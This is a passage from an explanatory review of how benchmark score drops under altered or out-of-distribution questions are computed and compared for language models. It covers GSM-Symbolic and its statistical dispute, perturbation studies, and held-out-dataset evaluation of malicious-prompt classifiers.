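| GPT-4o | 95.2 | 95.0 | 94.9 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| o1-mini | 95.1 | 93.0 | 94.5 | 0.6 | −1.5 |

The 100 original questions match the variants more closely, because the variants come from them, but a score on 100 questions is noisy. The choice of baseline doubles the drop for Phi-3.5-mini and changes its sign for o1-mini.

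Some gaps in the full table are probably errors. Llama3-8B and its instruction-tuned version have the same score on the variants, 74.6%, although they scored 61% and 74% on the originals. If that score is right, Llama3-8B improved by 13.6 points when the numbers changed. Gemma-7B and its instruction-tuned version also share a score.

A baseline from one paper isn't comparable with a new score from another. Phi-3-mini scores 75.7% on GSM8K in the GSM1k paper and 83.7% in *GSM-Symbolic*. This eight-point difference, which comes from how the test was run, is larger than most of the drops under discussion.

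Mirzadeh and colleagues also ran some tests in which they changed only the names. Most scores stayed close to the originals, whereas changing the numbers lowered them more. A model would show this pattern if it had memorised the answers, because only new numbers change the answer, but also if it found the new arithmetic harder.

The most quoted result in *GSM-Symbolic* is an accuracy drop of "up to 65%" after an irrelevant clause was added to each question, such as a remark that some of the fruit was smaller than average. Models often subtracted the smaller fruit. The 65% is in percentage points, since Phi-3-mini fell from 83.7% to 18.0%, a relative drop of 78%. Phi-2 lost fewer points, about 45, but had a larger relative drop of 80%. One of the strongest models at the time, o1-preview, lost 17.5 points, a relative drop of 18%. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic*, a later post about newer models, reports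 that people still commonly cite the paper.

The third way is to rewrite each problem as a small program that can produce new versions. Srivastava, M B and colleagues (2024), in *Functional Benchmarks for Robust Evaluation of Reasoning Performance, and the Reasoning Gap*, did this for part of MATH, a harder mathematics benchmark. Their *reasoning gap* is a percentage drop:

reasoning gap = (accuracy on the original − accuracy on the new versions) / accuracy on the original

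They found gaps from 58.35% to 80.31%, and expected better prompts to reduce them. With gaps of 58.35% and 80.31%, a model with 50% accuracy on the original problems would have 21% and 10% accuracy on the new versions, which are absolute drops of 29 and 40 points. The gap also depends on how one scores several versions of a problem. If a model has an independent 80% chance of solving each version, including the original, but must solve three new versions to get credit, its accuracy falls to 51%. That is a reasoning gap of 36%, even though the new versions are no harder.

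### The dispute over GSM-Symbolic

Whether the GSM-Symbolic drops are larger than chance would produce depends on what is treated as random. Phi-3.5-mini averaged 82.1% on the 50 sets of variants, with a standard deviation of 3.4 points between sets. The standard error of that average is 0.48 points, so the model's score of 88% on the originals is about 12 standard errors higher. Mirzadeh and colleagues used this kind of test, which treats the 88% as exact, and found significant differences for the overwhelming majority of models.

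Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov objected in *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* (ICLR Blogposts) that both scores are estimates. A score of 88% on 100 questions has a standard error of 3.2 points, and once this is included, the difference is only about 1.8 standard errors. Mirzadeh and colleagues concede that their results are not significant under these assumptions, but they reject the assumptions. In their view, someone who understands a simple problem should solve it every time the names change, so a correct answer should not be treated as a matter of chance.

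If there is nothing special about the original questions, they are simply a 51st set from the same templates, and the model's 88% on them is 1.7 standard deviations above its average on the other 50. That is unusual but not very surprising for one model. However, 21 of the 25 models did better on the originals than on the average set. If the models were independent, the chance of such a one-sided result would be below one in 1,000. But they all answered the same 100 questions, so one feature of those questions could have helped all of them.

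Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, found such a feature. The variants contain larger numbers than the originals, although Mirzadeh and colleagues had said that the range did not increase significantly. Długosz and colleagues measured the number load of a question by adding the base-10 logarithms of its whole numbers. A question with the numbers 20 and 50 has a load of 3, and one with 200 and 500 has a load of 5. They then ran 20 of the models again and fitted this formula to each model's answers:

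log-odds of a correct answer = easiness of the template + effect of being a variant + effect of number load

Without the last term, the variants had a significant effect on eight of the 20 models. With it, the effect was no longer significant for four of those eight. The count of eight was not corrected for running 20 tests, of which about one would be significant by chance.

The 12 models without a significant drop may also have lost accuracy, because a test with only 100 templates can easily miss a true drop of five or six points. But the re-analysis does show that the data can't support a general claim about all the models.

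Arithmetic errors could explain part of Gemma2-9B-it's 7.9-point drop from GSM8K to the variants. Mirzadeh and colleagues argued that arithmetic could not explain the drops, because the model got 98.9% of the equations in its solutions right on GSM8K and 98.3% on the variants. But a solution usually needs several equations. If it needs four and the errors are independent, the chance of getting them all right falls from 95.7% to 93.4%, which accounts for 2.3 points of the drop.

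Długosz and colleagues also changed the format of the eight worked examples in the prompt. Five of the eight affected models showed no significant drop with any of four new formats. When the models wrote code and left the calculation to a computer, the effect of large numbers was no longer significant. For two models, Gemma-2-9B and Mathstral-7B, the researchers found no better explanation than reliance on patterns from the training data. All 20 models are older and have fewer than 30 billion parameters, so the results are weak evidence about current frontier models.

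### Altered questions in 2026

Newer studies test stronger models and more kinds of alteration, but the size of the drop still depends on how the researchers choose the altered questions. *GSM-SEM* (2026) generates variants of GSM8K and filters them at several levels of strictness. Without a filter, Grok 3's drop is 1.1%, which is not significant, and Llama 3.1-405B's is 4.8%. With the strictest filter, the drops are 14.0% and 13.5%, so Grok 3's becomes the larger of the two.

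Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, altered the questions of six multiple-choice benchmarks in ways that should not affect the right answer. In the cases they checked, 99.8% of the altered questions kept all the crucial information. They sorted the alterations into four groups and calculated

drop = score on the original questions − lowest score for any alteration in the group

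The table gives these drops in percentage points, averaged over the six benchmarks. Padding means extra characters, such as quotation marks or blank lines, around the question.

| Model | Typing and spacing | Padding | Added text | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
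| Llama-3.1-8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, both from 2025, were almost as sensitive to typing errors and odd spacing as the smaller models, but much less sensitive to padding than Llama-3.1-8B. The score drops are worst-case figures, so they overstate the effect of a typical alteration and tend to be larger for groups with more alterations.

Romanou and colleagues propose a second measure that doesn't use the original score as a baseline. They record whether the model answers each version of a question correctly, and split the variance of these results into two parts. The first comes from questions that are consistently easy or hard for the model, and the second from results that change between versions of the same question. Their *brittleness score* is the second part divided by the total variance. It is about a half for most of the open models and over a quarter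 for the two commercial ones.

A more accurate model can have a worse brittleness score even if its answers are more stable. Consider two invented models.

| | Always right | Always wrong | Right in half of the versions | Accuracy | Brittleness score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker model | 80% | 10% | 10% | 85% | 20% |
| Stronger model | 94% | 1% | 5% | 96.5% | 37% |

The stronger model has half as many unstable answers, but its brittleness score is high because the total variance shrinks even faster as accuracy approaches 100%. A model that guesses also gets a high score, because its answers change at random. Romanou and colleagues suggest that MMLU and GPQA, two of the six benchmarks, have high brittleness scores because modern models have nearly mastered them, but guessing on hard questions would also produce high scores.

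They also found that a single alteration changed the ranking of six open models in 63% of cases. Many of these ranking changes are small. Swapping two adjacent models out of six lowers the rank correlation from 1 to 0.94, and the mildest alterations gave average correlations of about 0.9. Quotation marks and blank lines had a much larger effect, with correlations as low as 0.63.

Percentages of small gaps can mislead here too. When Claude Opus 4.5 reasoned step by step, its average drop shrank from 2.79 to 2.38 points. Romanou and colleagues call this a 17% reduction, but the 0.41-point difference is 15% of the starting value and 17% of the new one.

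*Prompt PerturbAItions* (Shimgekar, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) added one word to each question, such as a polite word, an insult or an unrelated word like "banana". It reports the percentage change from each model's baseline, which is the performance drop rate with the sign reversed. The results for unrelated words follow.

| Model | Original questions | With an unrelated word | Absolute drop | Percentage change |
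|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 64.7 | 60.3 | 4.4 points | −6.9% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 59.1 | 45.9 | 13.2 points | −22.3% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 24.4 | 15.7 | 8.7 points | −35.7% |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 11.1 | 10.0 | 1.1 points | −10.0% |

Gemma had the largest percentage drop, but Gemini lost the most points. The baselines were low partly because the models had to answer in a single token, so they could not work through a mathematics problem before answering. When the models could answer freely, the effects were smaller and mostly not significant, so the large drops may not apply to ordinary use.

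Shimgekar and colleagues conclude that accuracy falls as the added words become more toxic. Their table only partly supports this. For six of the seven models, including GPT-5-nano and Gemini, unrelated words lowered accuracy more than the most toxic ones did, so much of the effect may come from having an odd extra word in the question.

### Collapse points and mixed alterations

Golsefid (2026), in *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations*, returned to the 100 original questions behind GSM-Symbolic. An AI model generated altered versions of seven kinds, and automatic checks left 4,473 tests, sorted into five levels of severity. Each model's baseline is its average over three runs on the unaltered questions. Its *collapse point* for a given kind of alteration is the first level where

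accuracy < 0.8 × baseline

This is the level at which the percentage drop first exceeds 20%. Golsefid chose a relative threshold so that models of different ability would be comparable, but the absolute drop that counts as collapse still depends on a model's starting score.

| Model | Baseline | Threshold | Absolute drop at the threshold | Error ratio at the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 98.0 | 78.4 | 19.6 points | 10.8 |
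| gemini-2.5-flash | 94.3 | 75.4 | 18.9 points | 4.3 |
| gpt-4o-mini | 89.3 | 71.4 | 17.9 points | 2.7 |
| phi4-mini | 72.3 | 57.8 | 14.5 points | 1.5 |

Errors by o4-mini can increase tenfold before it counts as collapsing, while phi4-mini collapses when its errors increase by about half. Chance can also affect the result near the threshold. The 600 tests with contradictory instructions amount to about 120 per level, so the margin of error is about seven points at 80% accuracy.

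None of the four models collapsed when Golsefid paraphrased or reformatted the questions. Two of them, o4-mini and gemini-2.5-flash, also withstood typing errors, irrelevant sentences and longer contexts, while gpt-4o-mini collapsed at the mildest level of irrelevant sentences. All four collapsed at some level of contradictory instructions. With irrelevant sentences, o4-mini scored 96.6% on a measure that gives more weight to heavily altered questions. In the earlier study, o1-mini scored 66.0% on variants of the same problems that included an irrelevant clause. The added text differs, so the two scores aren't directly comparable, but they suggest newer models handle such distractions much better.

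The seventh kind of test makes the question unanswerable, so the correct response is to say so. The gap between these scores and a baseline from ordinary questions therefore reflects a change of task as well as a change of input. Its levels are also different types of unanswerable question rather than increasing amounts of the same change. The highest level contains questions with an impossible premise, which three of the models recognised less than 10% of the time. These questions help explain why accuracy across all kinds of test falls so sharply at that level, from a baseline of 98% to 65% for o4-mini.

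In *GSM-Plus-BN*, Paul, Karim and colleagues (2026) likewise combine several kinds of change. They translated GSM-Plus, an altered version of GSM8K, into Bangla and tested six open models on 1,000 original questions and eight variants of each. Some variants only reword the question or change its numbers. Others add a step to the calculation, which makes the problem harder, or remove necessary information, which changes what the model should do. An average over all eight types can't show whether a model is sensitive to wording.

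A Bangla benchmark also has two possible baselines. Suppose a model scores 95% on the English originals, 90% on the Bangla originals and 75% on the Bangla variants. The alterations account for 15 points, but the drop from the English score is 20. The best score on the Bangla originals was 96.08%, by GPT-OSS-20B. Each question in a single run of 1,000 is worth 0.1 points, so that score must come from a different number of answers. Readers would need that number, and the corresponding one for the variants, to calculate the margin of error.

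These differences in method make the published drops hard to compare. Suppose a model scores 60% on the original questions and 58%, 55% and 45% on three increasingly altered versions.

| Method | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Romanou and colleagues | Original score minus the lowest altered score | 15 points |
| Shimgekar and colleagues | Change in the average score, divided by the original score | −12% |
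| Golsefid | First level below 80% of the original score | Level 3 |

All three describe the same answers. Comparing models across such studies requires applying one formula to all the original scores.

### Distance and difficulty as the shift

Some researchers deal with not knowing what a language model has seen by training it further on a set they choose and defining OOD data by distance from that set. In *Rethinking RL Evaluation*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained two Qwen2.5 models by reinforcement learning that rewarded correct final answers. The training set was 2,000 problems with similar meanings, as measured by a program that converts text into vectors. The test problems came in five groups of 80, ordered by distance from the centre of the training set. The table shows how many points each model gained over the version without this training.

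| Model | Closest | Second | Third | Fourth | Farthest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters | 2.25 | 1.25 | 0.00 | −1.00 | −3.75 |
| 7 billion parameters | 7.25 | 6.50 | 5.00 | 1.25 | −2.50 |

The baseline is the untrained model's score on the same problems, so a harder group doesn't in itself produce a loss. This makes the design more informative than simply comparing scores on near and distant problems. But each group has only 80 problems, so a loss of 2.5 points is two problems. If a tenth of the answers changed in either direction, the margin of error for one group would be about seven points. The steady decline in both models is better evidence than the negative values at the end, which chance could easily explain.

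Chen and colleagues also propose an *oracle performance gap*, which compares ordinary training with training on the test questions themselves:

oracle performance gap = (score after training on the test set − score after training on the training set) / score after training on the test set

The gap here is the target drop expressed as a percentage, with the test questions as training data. For reinforcement learning on GSM8K, the smaller model scored 88.0% after training on the test set and 87.0% after ordinary training, a gap of 1.1%. On MATH, both scores were 64.6%. Chen and colleagues conclude that these benchmarks can no longer reveal failures to generalise. But models may not memorise answers well under reinforcement learning, which would make the comparison model too weak to reveal a failure. When Chen and colleagues instead trained the same model on the MATH test answers by imitation,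 the gap was 22%. That figure is for ordinary training on worked solutions, and it would be 57% for ordinary training on only questions and final answers.

*Rethinking Easy-to-Hard* uses longer problems for its OOD test. For one type of arithmetic problem, it trains models on solutions with one to five steps and tests them on solutions with six to 18. The gap necessarily includes a difference in difficulty, because each extra step is another chance to make a mistake. Even before this training, when the models had no special preparation for short problems, they scored lower on the longer ones.

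| Model | Average for 1–5 steps | 11 or more steps | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.2-1B, before training | 64% | 3% | 61 points |
| Llama3.2-1B, after training | 96% | 27% | 69 points |
| Llama3.2-3B, before training | 83% | 44% | 39 points |
| Llama3.2-3B, after training | 99% | 87% | 12 points |

Training raised the 1B model's scores on both short and long problems but widened the gap between them, because its scores on the long problems had started so close to zero.

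Assuming that steps are independent and equally likely to succeed gives a rough estimate of how much of the drop comes from length alone. Under that assumption, a model that solves 90% of five-step problems should solve 0.9², or 81%, of ten-step problems. The trained 1B model solved 90% of five-step problems but 60% of ten-step problems, so its steps became less reliable in longer problems. The trained 3B model solved 98% and 94%. The predicted ten-step score is 96%, so extra length alone accounts for about half of its four-point drop.

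### Holding out whole datasets

Researchers who train a classifier on top of a language model can choose the classifier's training data, even if only the developer knows what the language model was trained on. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, trained classifiers on a language model's internal activations to distinguish malicious prompts from harmless ones. The 105,000 prompts came from 18 datasets.

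In ordinary cross-validation, the researcher divides all the prompts at random into five parts and tests on each part after training on the other four. Every test prompt comes from a dataset that also supplied training prompts. Fomin compared this with leaving out one whole dataset at a time. With activations from Llama-3.1-8B, the area under the ROC curve was 0.996 in cross-validation and 0.912 with whole datasets held out. Fomin reports the difference as 8.4 percentage points, but it looks much larger when calculated with other formulas.

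| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute drop | 0.996 − 0.912 | 8.4 points |
| Percentage drop | 0.084 / 0.996 | 8.4% |
| Loss of the margin over chance | 0.084 / (0.996 − 0.5) | 17% |
| Rise in misordered pairs | (1 − 0.912) / (1 − 0.996) | 22-fold |

The absolute and percentage drops agree because the baseline is close to 1. The last row compares how often the classifier scores a harmless prompt above a malicious one, which is 4 in 1,000 pairs in cross-validation and 88 in 1,000 when it hasn't seen the dataset. This is a 22-fold rise, though the true ratio could be anywhere from 19 to 25 because the published areas are rounded to three decimal places. A security team that expected almost no mistakes would learn more from this rise than from the 8% drop, but it would also need the error rates at the threshold it plans to use.

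One likely cause is that the classifier learned to recognise the datasets. Six of them contain only malicious prompts and five only harmless ones, so identifying a prompt's dataset is often enough to classify the prompt correctly. A separate classifier identified the dataset 96.6% of the time.

However, the pooled area of 0.912 may exaggerate the failure. A different classifier scores each held-out dataset, and pooling compares scores across classifiers. If one classifier gives higher scores overall, harmless prompts from its dataset can rank above malicious prompts from another, even if each classifier ranks its own dataset's prompts well.

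Per-dataset accuracy doesn't have this problem. For six datasets with an official test set, Fomin compared a classifier trained on other prompts from the same dataset with one that wasn't. This is close to the mixed-to-test setting in WILDS, so most of the dataset's difficulty cancels out. Without that training, accuracy was 1.2 to 25.4 points lower, which confirms that the classifiers generalise poorly to some new datasets and shows how much the pooled figure hides. Fomin also tried several standard remedies, including giving some training examples more weight, but none closed the gap.
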